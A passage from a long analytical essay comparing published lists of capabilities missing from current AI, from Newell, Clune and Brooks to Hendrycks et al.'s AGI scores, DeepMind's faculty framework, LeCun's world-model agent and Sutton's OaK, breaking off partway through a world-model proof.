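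AI benchmarks invite the same mistake, because two systems can earn the same score by different methods. But Newell explicitly excused AI from his complaint. He thought it did accumulate, since new programs kept turning up that did everything their predecessors did and more. One of his remedies for psychology even resembles a language model: a single program that reads the instructions for many different tasks and then performs them all. (The others were to build models complete enough to carry out an experimental task, and to pick one complex activity, such as chess, and study the whole of it.)

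Newell's paper therefore supports building whole working systems more than listing what is missing. If one team fixes memory in one system and another team fixes planning in a second, nobody yet has an agent with both fixes.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, applied the worry to machine learning, describing most research in the field as the first phase of an unspoken two-phase plan called the "manual path". Researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence, and then somebody has to assemble them into one enormously complicated machine. A deliberately partial table in the paper lists nearly sixty possible blocks, from ways of connecting a network's layers to causal reasoning and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think).

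Clune expected combining the blocks to be extraordinarily difficult. A version of one block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and sixty blocks make 1,770 pairs to check, not counting larger groups. Engineers would also struggle to find faults in a machine whose parts they only half understand. The most ambitious combinations at the time joined around six to thirteen blocks. Research culture was another obstacle, because it rewarded small teams for publishing a few papers a year, while assembly might need an effort like the Apollo programme.

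Clune preferred to have algorithms do as much of the work as possible. One algorithm would search for network designs, another would learn how to learn, and a third would generate the environments to learn in. Evolution shows that a simple process can produce intelligence, though it used an enormous amount of computation. Clune was highly uncertain but thought this route was more likely to produce general intelligence first, and wanted researchers to pursue both routes.

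Language models took a path between the two. People designed the transformer by hand, and it contains several blocks from Clune's table, including attention, skip connections and layer normalisation. But training on text gave the models many abilities together, so nobody built separate modules for most of them. Clune's warning about assembly applies less to abilities that one network learns together, but it still applies to memory stores, tools and other parts that developers attach. Also, most of Clune's blocks are mechanisms that somebody would have to fit together, whereas most of Goel's entries are abilities.

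### A complete agent at every step

Brooks had given a different answer to the assembly problem in a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*. He proposed building a complete creature at every stage, letting it loose in the real world, and adding the next ability only when the existing ones worked. Integration then happens gradually, without a second phase.

*Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991), a reply to Brooks, explains the design through an imaginary insect that feeds on sugar and has to escape slow predators. The insect has separate skills for feeding, wandering, avoiding obstacles and running away, all active at once. If something looms in front of it, the skill for stopping short overrides the others. The insect has no map of the world and makes no plans, though it seems to choose among goals. Its designer wired in the order of priority among its skills, and its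 surroundings determine the rest of its behavior.

Kirsh doubted that such skills would lead to higher ones. He argued that a creature with concepts can do things that layers of reactions alone cannot, such as recognising someone it met yesterday or considering how things might have been different. Brooks believed that only a small part of human activity needs concepts, but Kirsh thought people use them constantly and quickly, for instance whenever they choose words for a sentence.

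The later record supports Brooks on engineering and Kirsh on where the approach would lead. Brooks reported in 2018 that the approach had put more than 20 million robots into people's homes. It had not produced general intelligence, and neither had symbolic AI, neural networks or traditional robotics. On a rough scale of his own, Brooks gave each of the four approaches eight or nine points and a human child six hundred. An engineer who builds complete agents can be sure that the parts work together and still not know which part to add next, so Brooks wrote a list of what was missing.

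Researchers have since applied the idea of a complete agent to software. *Intelligence without Robots*, another reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real environments for agents, partly because experiments there take less money and expertise than those with robots. Developers of today's coding agents follow much the same plan. They release a whole working system, see where it fails in use, and extend it. This largely answers Newell's and Clune's concern about assembly, at least for work an agent can do on a computer.

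### A step towards what?

A system that works as a whole may still not lead to general intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) revives a complaint by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic of AI in the 1960s and 1970s. Dreyfus objected to the "first-step fallacy", the belief that every improvement in a program, however small, moves the field along a continuum that ends in general intelligence. He quoted his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

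Measuring the monkey's height would show progress toward the moon, but no tree is tall enough to reach it, and climbing does not lead to a rocket. Mitchell collects claims that she thinks mistake this kind of progress for a step toward the goal. Admirers called the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM said something similar about Watson, its quiz-playing system.

She also explains why such claims are tempting. People are largely unaware of how much their brains do when they see, move or hold a conversation, so they tend to assume that what is hard for them is hard in general. A machine that wins at chess therefore seems close to one that can cross a crowded pavement. The names researchers give their work also mislead people. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott suggested that programmers who have called a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" should rename it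 "G0034" and see whether they can still persuade anyone that it understands something. Mitchell finds the same wishful naming in benchmarks. Machines had beaten the human scores on tests with "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" in their titles, often through shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the questions that give away the answer.

The fallacy is real, but it is hard to tell in advance who is committing it. One of Mitchell's examples is a description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3 is a direct ancestor of today's agents, and holding a conversation, which she counted among the hardest challenges for machines, soon became their most familiar use. Another example is a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious. The forecast was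 far too early, but the perceptron was a forerunner of the networks that did learn to talk, whereas Deep Blue had no such descendants.

A list can help researchers tell progress toward general intelligence from progress on a single task, if it makes them name the missing ability that each advance improved. Improving Deep Blue's chess did not supply an ability that other fields also lacked. The claim that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt was about a general ability, and other researchers could check it.

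#### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Common sense, which Dreyfus and Mitchell both regard as the great obstacle, is the best example of how such an entry can go wrong. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test for it, named after Terry Winograd, whose language program Newell had admired. In a typical item, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and has to say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if you change "big" to "small", it becomes the suitcase. The two sentences have the same grammatical structure, so a reader has to know something about objects and containers to answer correctly.

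Many researchers expected that a machine would need a store of everyday knowledge, and some way of reasoning with it, to do well. The best entry in a public contest in 2016 got 58% right. By 2019, large language models with some extra training on similar sentences scored above 90% without being given a separate mechanism for common sense.

Researchers then disagreed about what the test had measured. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that the models were using word associations, so they wrote about 44,000 new problems, called WinoGrande, and filtered out those that could be solved that way. The best models of 2019 scored between 59% and 79%, depending on how many of the problems they had trained on, compared with 94% for people. That suggests the earlier scores overstated the models' common sense. But models soon improved on the filtered problems too, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% on them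 in 2023.

Common sense belonged on a list of what was missing in 2011, in the sense that machines lacked it and needed it. But people were wrong to assume that closing the gap would take a special component. They were also wrong to treat one kind of sentence as a measure of the whole ability, which left them arguing about whether the gap had closed even after scores had risen.

### Patel's dilemma

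In a 2025 essay, Patel points out that AI companies pay suppliers to build training environments in which models practise skills such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. The companies are, in effect, working through a very long list of missing skills one at a time. Patel argues that training these skills in beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not close if they won't. He therefore finds it odd to be enthusiastic about this kind of training and also expect AGI within a few years.

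The argument rests on the view that human workers are valuable because they can learn a new task from a few explanations and some practice. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem they could easily train a model to solve. Patel thinks this misses the point, because that laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, the next task will be just as particular, and nobody can afford a training run for each.

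He makes the same point about robots. People can quickly learn to operate existing robots by remote control and do useful work with them, so the hardware is good enough. The robots lack a system that learns as quickly as the operator, so companies go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that the companies may need only enough trained-in skill to automate AI research, after which automated researchers will work out how to learn from experience. He finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn will solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century, and adds that nobody needs to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides in order to automate AI research. His first objection looks weaker now than in December 2025. METR found that AI had probably contributed to a doubling of Anthropic's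 pace, which suggests that models can speed up research without learning as people do, though they did so mainly by assisting staff.

Training a model to make slides is even weaker evidence that a company believes AGI is far away. The company may do it because customers will pay for it this year. It may also be unsure when models will be able to learn on the job, and want a product in the meantime.

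The other reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but answers that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company, which training in advance can't supply.

#### If skills transfer part of the way

Patel's two possibilities leave out a large middle ground, in which trained-in skills carry over to some tasks that nobody trained for. Suppose that an economy contains $N$ distinct tasks and that each training environment teaches one of them and brings $g$ others within reach. If the environments do not overlap, covering everything takes

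$$\frac{N}{1+g}$$

of them. With 100,000 tasks and no transfer, the companies need 100,000 environments. If each one brings 99 other tasks along, they need 1,000, which a rich company could plausibly build. The sum leaves out Patel's best point, which is that $N$ isn't fixed, because the same person's tasks change from one day to the next. Transfer can make training in advance affordable for work that many firms share. It leaves a remainder that the model has to pick up from instructions, documents or its own notes.

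There is evidence for some transfer and for its limits. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), observes that models trained on checkable problems develop problem-solving strategies by themselves, as R1-Zero did. Those strategies help with problems the model has never seen, but they come from training on mathematics and code, and do not show that skill in one field spreads to another. R1's gains over its predecessor were much larger in mathematics than in software engineering, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning.

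Patel's own expectations also fit the middle case better than his dilemma does. He thinks continual learning will arrive gradually, as learning from examples in the prompt did after GPT-3 demonstrated it. He expects that a company will release an early version, competitors will copy and improve it, and reaching human level may take another five to ten years. During that time, a model could learn some of a job in training and some of it at work. Even if it never met Patel's 95% standard, it could still do a large part of many people's jobs.

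If that is how things go, a list of missing capabilities is most useful when it has a few entries that each apply broadly. "Can build a financial model in Excel" is a product feature that companies will add when a customer asks for it. Achieving "Can learn an unfamiliar program from a colleague's explanation" would remove thousands of such entries at once, and even partial progress would remove some.

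## What do existing lists of missing capabilities contain?

Goel's list is one of several, and they draw on different sources. Some are based on intelligence tests or laboratory research on the human mind. Others come from designing an agent on paper and noting which of its parts nobody can build yet. The people who run AI companies tend to name whatever their own systems keep getting wrong. The starting point partly determines what a list can include.

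### Abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed list. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each one. It bases that range on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped most major intelligence tests since the late 1990s.

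That theory grew out of factor analysis, in which psychologists give many short tests to a large number of people and look for scores that rise and fall together. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test will probably do well on another, but their vocabulary score is a weaker predictor of how well they can mentally rotate a shape. Psychologists treat a cluster of tests with correlated scores as evidence of a "broad ability", such as visual processing, and each broad ability contains several narrow ones.

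The theory's standard version has 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) lists alongside the machine version. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six, mostly to do with the body and the senses, including smell, touch and physical coordination. They also split long-term memory into storage and retrieval and merged two kinds of speed, which left ten abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100.

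| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number to it | 2 | 4 |
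| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text, or react to a signal, quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples, and let anyone grade a system using the best tests available at the time, rather than a fixed set of questions. Some tasks have a definite pass mark. For deduction, a system earns 2 points if it reaches the human level of 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions, and still does well when the grader checks that it hasn't memorised the answers.

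Induction, which means finding the rule behind what one has observed, carries 4 points. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person looks at a grid of shapes with one missing and works out what belongs there. Hendrycks and colleagues use private sets of these puzzles, once as pictures and once described in words. For each format, they compare the system with a human population and convert its percentile $p$ into points:

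$$\text{points}(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & p < 50 \\ 1 & 50 \le p < 90 \\ 2 & p \ge 90 \end{cases}$$

GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points. Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, and Laura Hiscott report in AI Frontiers that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on such puzzles when they were presented in words rather than pictures. This suggests that the models had more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them.

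#### The zero for memory storage

To make sure a system is using long-term memory, the examiner has to ask the question in a new session with external tools such as internet search turned off. In one example, the examiner introduces several fictional people, gives the system 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks for one person's hobby. In another, a user mentions a change in weight and, a week's worth of experience later, asks the system to calculate their body mass index. The system should use the new weight without a reminder. In a third, the system learns a made-up cipher and later has to encrypt a message when given only the cipher's name.

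Both models scored zero on all three parts of this ability: linking unrelated things, remembering the gist of a story, and recalling something word for word. These scores were almost inevitable because the models' weights were fixed and their context windows were empty.

GPT-5's other losses had more varied causes. Khoja and Hiscott report that it gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts without internet access. It scored 59.7% on MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of a space it has seen from several angles. That was above GPT-4o's 38.8% but below the average person's score. Khoja and Hiscott thought the weakness in hearing might just reflect the companies' priorities, because the start-up Sesame AI had already built much better voice models. They expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which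 they thought would need a breakthrough.

These scores are for models from 2023 and August 2025, and there seems to be no official score for a later model. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A month later, Jolakoski and colleagues used GPT-5's scores as their measure of a leading model. In a note later added to the article, AI Frontiers quotes Khoja as more confident in his forecast because of "the latest batch of models", but he gave no new score.

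#### Do human abilities divide up machines?

Factor analysis identifies abilities from how people differ from one another, and AI models may differ in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, and did not assume that on-the-spot reasoning, which strongly predicts people's performance on other mental tests, does the same for AI. They gave the ten abilities equal weight because they didn't know which mattered most in a machine.

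*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI models have a stable set of abilities. On four benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024, so a model that did well on one nearly always did well on the rest. After reasoning models arrived, that dimension accounted for only 64%. Within a couple of years, a change in training had apparently altered which skills went together, though four benchmarks are far too few to reveal ten abilities. Researchers would have to check whether the human categories still fit each new type of model.

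How the list divides abilities also affects how large a gap looks. An older version of the theory of human abilities treated memory storage and retrieval as one ability. If the list did the same, it would have nine abilities, and GPT-5 would score about 61% instead of 57%, with no improvement in its memory.

This scheme gives little weight to some of what Goel wanted from an agent. Planning is worth 1 point in 100 and is tested with puzzles such as fitting visits to three cities around the available flights. Adaptation is also worth 1 point. It is tested with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player has to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and then notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 got the point for planning but not the one for adaptation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the definition leaves out autonomous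 agency and doesn't settle whether performing well in response to prompts is enough. A system could therefore score 100% without anyone having seen it carry a project through for a month, which intelligence tests weren't designed to measure in people either.

### Faculties from cognitive science

Google DeepMind's first scheme for measuring progress, *Levels of AGI*, graded systems without listing the abilities they needed. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the six grades that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023: No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. The researchers graded narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program could be rated Superhuman as a narrow system and a chatbot only Emerging as a general one. The grades depended on what a system could do, not on how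 it did it.

The standard was demanding. Todd explains that it compared systems with people skilled at the task and graded each system by the share of those people it could beat. The median was the first important mark. Todd thinks the comparison with skilled people is sensible because employers don't hire at random for specialised jobs. But a grade doesn't show why a system falls short or what researchers should work on next.

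In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Shane Legg, tried to fill that gap. They derived ten faculties from a wider range of research than intelligence testing, including brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. They regard the list as a starting point for further work.

Eight of the capabilities are basic. Perception takes in images, sounds and text, and generation produces speech, writing, movements and computer commands. Attention means concentrating on what matters while still noticing the unexpected. Learning has six kinds, including forming concepts and picking up a skill by watching someone else. Memory includes facts, events and skills, as well as remembering to do something at the right moment. Reasoning includes deduction, analogy and finding the best explanation for a set of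 observations. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as judging how likely an answer is to be right. Executive functions include planning, suppressing a habitual response and switching between tasks.

The other two faculties combine the basic ones. Problem solving ranges from everyday physics to scientific discovery. Social cognition includes reading people's expressions, working out what they believe, and cooperating or negotiating with them. Burnell and colleagues also put persuasion and deception under social cognition, and note that these could be harmful. A complete description of human intelligence can therefore include capabilities that nobody should want to add to a machine.

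Burnell and colleagues distinguish failures of learning, where a system cannot take in a new fact, from failures of memory, where it takes in the fact but later loses it. They also treat forgetting as an ability in its own right, because a system that keeps everything will have trouble finding what is current and relevant. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can keep information, but award no points for discarding it.

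#### How the comparison would work

Burnell and colleagues propose testing each system on a broad set of private tasks for each faculty. An independent body would check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it should have finished upper secondary school or the equivalent. Each system's profile would then show its percentile in this sample on each of the ten faculties.

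A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten could match at least half the sample on each. That is a more demanding standard than it may sound, because few people are above average at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities do tend to go together, so the real number would be higher, but many people who hold down ordinary jobs would still fail. This is a reasonable way to test for breadth, provided nobody reads "above the median on all ten" as a description of the average person.

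The paper's three profiles are hypothetical. It contains no results for real systems, partly because good tests were lacking. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They said that many of the good benchmarks for other abilities were public, so a model might have seen the answers in training. They were working with academic researchers on private replacements.

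Six months later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with tests and frameworks going back to Turing's imitation game. Astra had results in reasoning, software, science, computer use and other fields, but still nobody had directly evaluated it on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. A capability that has no good test can stay on a list of missing capabilities for years after the systems have changed.

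Burnell and colleagues deliberately left a system's speed, tendencies and creativity out of the ten faculties. Speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, so they would measure it separately for every task. Tendencies, such as how readily a system takes risks, matter for safety but are not abilities. The researchers were unsure whether creativity could be isolated and scored objectively, or whether it was anything more than intelligent behaviour in general. They therefore included only some of the processes behind it, such as producing a variety of ideas.

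### LeCun's agent with a world model

An engineer can also make a list by designing the finished machine and comparing it with what exists. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, did this in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He was mainly concerned that a person can learn to drive in tens of hours and a machine cannot. He suggested that the person already has a good idea of how objects behave, and so can foresee, without trying it, what would happen if the car left the road.

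The central part of the design is therefore a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the agent takes an action. The design has five other modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world. The cost module computes a number for how bad a state is for the agent. The actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

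To act, the agent first estimates the current state $s_0$. The actor then proposes a sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$, and the world model $f$ predicts the state after each one. The actor revises the sequence until it finds the one with the lowest total predicted cost:

$$\min_{a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The agent carries out the first action or two, observes the result, and plans again. Suppose a robot has to clear a table with a cup near the edge. The world model predicts that sweeping an arm across the table would knock the cup off, the cost module gives the broken cup a high cost, and the actor searches for another movement. The robot learns to avoid the sweep without having to break a cup. Planning every movement would be slow, so the agent can also train a fast, reactive policy to copy the plans that worked.

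The cost module has two parts. One is fixed by the designer and plays the role of drives such as hunger and pain. The other, the critic, learns to estimate future costs. LeCun meant the fixed part to control what the agent ultimately wants, and the designer could add costs that discourage dangerous behaviour.

#### Learning to predict the world

The hard part is obtaining a good world model. LeCun wanted the agent to learn most of it by watching, as infants seem to, before it does much of anything. A program could practise by predicting the next frame of a video, but most of the detail in a frame is both unpredictable and unimportant, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's solution, called a joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, converts the earlier part of the video $x$ and the later part $y$ into summaries and predicts only the summary. In outline, training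 reduces the error

$$\left\| \, \text{Enc}(y) - \text{Pred}\big(\text{Enc}(x), z\big) \right\|^2$$

where $\text{Enc}$ produces the summaries, $\text{Pred}$ makes the prediction, and $z$ stands for whatever the earlier part doesn't reveal, such as which way a car will turn at a junction. There is an easy way to cheat. If the encoder gives every video the same summary, the prediction is always perfect and completely useless. Training therefore needs an additional term that forces the summaries to stay informative.

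For long plans, LeCun proposed stacking several of these predictors. The top level would handle coarse steps over long periods ("get to the airport"), and each level below would find a way to achieve the step above it, down to individual movements. His 2022 paper left open how to train the whole system.

LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that language models lack four abilities, or have them only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and planning. He attributed all four gaps to the models' design, which has them produce one token after another without requiring them to predict the results of several possible actions and choose the best. The reasoning models released later that year consider alternatives, but only in words, and LeCun's objection was partly that text contains too little of what people and animals learn from seeing and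 moving.

Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, built part of the design. Its 2025 model, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then plan movements for picking up unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had not seen in training. This is some evidence that the method works for short physical tasks, but it doesn't test the larger claim that a general agent needs a world model. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs to develop AI based on world models.

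Hendrycks and colleagues include the same problem on their list, but as a small part of one ability. They test intuitive physics by asking a system whether a short video is plausible, one of several tasks that share the 4 points for visual perception. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models of October 2025 did only slightly better than chance on such a test. They expected ordinary engineering to improve the results significantly, whereas LeCun expects improvement to require a different kind of machine. Scores measure the size of a gap and not what it would take to close it, so they don't show this disagreement.

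### Sutton's agent that learns everything by living

Richard Sutton presented a rival design, called OaK, at a reinforcement learning conference in August 2025. The name stands for "options and knowledge", and a company called Oak Lab shares it. An option is a way of behaving combined with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk towards the door until you reach it". The knowledge is the agent's predictions of what will happen if it follows each option.

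In keeping with *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton required that the designer build in nothing about any particular world and that the agent learn everything while it is running. A language model does nearly the opposite. Sutton's reason is that the world is far larger than any agent, so no training in advance can cover what a particular agent will meet.

An OaK agent learns which situations lead to reward, as any reinforcement learning system does, but it also invents smaller problems for itself. The process goes roughly as follows:

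1. The agent constructs features, which are signals that describe its situation, and keeps the ones that turn out to be useful.
2. For each of the most useful features, it sets itself the problem of making that feature occur.
3. It learns an option that solves the problem.
4. It learns to predict where the option will lead and how much reward it will bring on the way.
5. It plans with these predictions, so that it can think in large steps.

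A delivery robot, for example, might learn to recognise when it is beside a charging point. Being there affects later reward, so the robot practises getting there from all over the building. It learns that the trip usually takes four minutes, and can then consider recharging before delivering the parcel without working through every turn of its wheels. New features can build on learned behaviours like this one, called options, so the agent can develop increasingly abstract ideas.

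The agent shouldn't chase a feature at any price. In outline, each subproblem asks it to maximise

$$\sum_{t} R_t \; + \; V(S_{\text{stop}}) \; + \; \kappa\, x_i(S_{\text{stop}})$$

where $R_t$ is the ordinary reward on the way, $V$ is the estimated value of the state in which it stops, $x_i$ is the strength of the feature there, and $\kappa$ is the size of the bonus for attaining it. The first two terms keep the robot from driving down the stairs to reach the charger sooner.

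Sutton acknowledged that parts of OaK don't work yet. The design needs neural networks that can keep learning indefinitely, but present ones tend to lose old knowledge, and sometimes the ability to learn, when they train on a stream of new experience. It also needs a reliable way to come up with good new features. The missing capabilities in OaK therefore include both things that language models don't do and things that Sutton's own field would have to invent before anyone could build the agent.

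In his interview with Patel, Sutton also complained that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. His second complaint was that they have no goal of their own in the world, so ordinary use provides no feedback on whether what they did was right. This applies less well to models trained with rewards for passing tests or finishing tasks, although that training normally ends before release.

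LeCun and Sutton agree that an agent should plan by predicting the consequences of its actions, but they disagree about how it should learn to predict them. LeCun relies mainly on watching, with reward playing a small part, while Sutton relies on acting and observing the results. If both are partly right, a researcher who treats either design as a list of requirements will spend time on mechanisms that the finished agent doesn't need.

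### What the heads of AI companies name

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, named four things that current systems lacked: consistency, continual learning, long-term planning and creativity. His list includes no tests for them, but he can see unreleased systems as well as released ones, which most academic researchers cannot.

Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean an even level of performance. A model may win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad and then get elementary arithmetic wrong because somebody phrased the question oddly. He thinks a truly general system would not be so uneven. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning from experience after its training ends. He also contrasts the short plans that models can make with the way people plan over years.

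Hassabis uses "creativity" to mean more than producing something new. One of his examples is whether a system that knew only what physicists knew in the early twentieth century could have arrived at general relativity. Another is whether a system could invent a game as good as Go, rather than only play Go brilliantly, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did in 2016. Both examples set the standard at the best any human has done, far above the well-educated adult that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard. Nearly all people would fall short of Hassabis's standard, so an agent could also fall short of it and still do most human work.

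A month later, Burnell and colleagues at Hassabis's own company left creativity off their list of faculties. They also note that a system may give very different answers when someone repeats a task, and they treat this as noise that makes its abilities harder to measure, whereas Hassabis counts it among the faults to fix. A customer who relies on a single attempt would notice the variation, even though an average over many attempts would conceal it.

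Hassabis had emphasized learning before. Khoja and Hiscott report that he named memory as a key missing capability in August 2025. That month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people wanted memory in their products, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that a model might learn within its context, perhaps by updating its weights as it went. The three run competing companies, and their agreement shows where those companies were likely to spend money. It is weaker evidence about what general intelligence requires, because chief executives have good reason to mention problems that customers complain about and researchers believe they can solve.

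### Where the lists agree

Learning after training and planning appear in almost every list, whatever its source, and Goel has related headings on memory and long action horizons. This agreement deserves some weight, but less than five independent opinions would, because Burnell and colleagues had read Hendrycks and colleagues, Hassabis runs the company where Burnell and colleagues worked, and everyone had used much the same models. Users can notice some failures, such as a chatbot forgetting a conversation overnight, without a theory of intelligence.

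The same word can also cover very different requirements. A system could pass the travel puzzle that Hendrycks and colleagues use to test planning but be unable to run a project for a year, which is closer to what Hassabis means by planning. Continual learning ranges from remembering a user's grocery list to learning everything while running, as Sutton's agent does. Anyone who reports that a capability is no longer missing therefore needs to say whose definition they are using.

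Other differences come from the definition each list starts from. Hendrycks and colleagues include hearing and speed because human intelligence tests do, though a deaf person can be highly intelligent and a slow agent might still make a scientific discovery. They leave out bodily skill because they wanted to measure only the mind. If the goal were a household robot, bodily skill would be near the top of the list.

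| Place on the lists | Item | Who includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurs | Learning after training | Hendrycks and colleagues (as memory storage), Burnell and colleagues, Sutton, Hassabis |
| Recurs | Planning | All five, for periods from a few steps to several years |
| Recurs | Predicting how the world behaves | LeCun and Sutton as a central part; Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues as a smaller item |
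| One list only | Attention and metacognition as separate faculties | Burnell and colleagues |
| One list only | Built-in drives | LeCun |
| One list only | Inventing one's own subproblems | Sutton |
| One list only | Consistency; creativity as a separate item | Hassabis |
| Depends on the definition | Speed | Hendrycks and colleagues (10 points); Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately |
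| Depends on the definition | Hearing | Hendrycks and colleagues (10 points); Burnell and colleagues as part of perception |
| Depends on the definition | Bodily skill | Burnell and colleagues as part of generation; Hendrycks and colleagues exclude it |

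## How can an assessment tell whether a capability is really missing?

Anyone who lists a capability as missing makes three claims: a generally intelligent agent needs it, current systems lack it, and the lack is holding them back. An assessment has to check each claim for every item on the list, because one can be true when another is false. Chatbots have no sense of smell, but an agent that keeps accounts doesn't need one. A model may have an ability that nobody has yet prompted it to use. And if an agent lacks two abilities it needs, adding one may change little without the other.

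### Is it needed?

Most entries are on the lists because people have the ability or because somebody's design calls for it. One entry, the ability to predict how the world behaves, which LeCun and Sutton both want in an agent, also has a mathematical argument behind it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can reach a wide enough range of goals, each taking several steps, must contain a predictive model of its environment, whether or not anybody built one in.

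Researchers use the term "world model" loosely, including for video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly to mean the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the agent's action.

The proof infers probabilities from an agent's choices, so the agent never has to state them. Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door that opens with a fixed probability each time it pushes, and then swings shut. An examiner who knows nothing about the door asks the robot to push it 20 times. Before starting, the robot must press one of two buttons. If it presses green, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome. The examiner repeats the test for every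 $k$ from 0 to 19 and notes where the robot changes from red to green. If the door opens 35% of the time, the change comes at $k = 7$, and the examiner recovers the probability by dividing 7 by 20.

#### The formal result

Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Richens and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that it sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as finding an engineer and then reporting a fault, or a choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent $\pi$ has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$,

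$$P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

The comparison is with the best possible agent, so an impossible goal doesn't count against anyone. From such an agent's choices alone, an examiner can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose error satisfies

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

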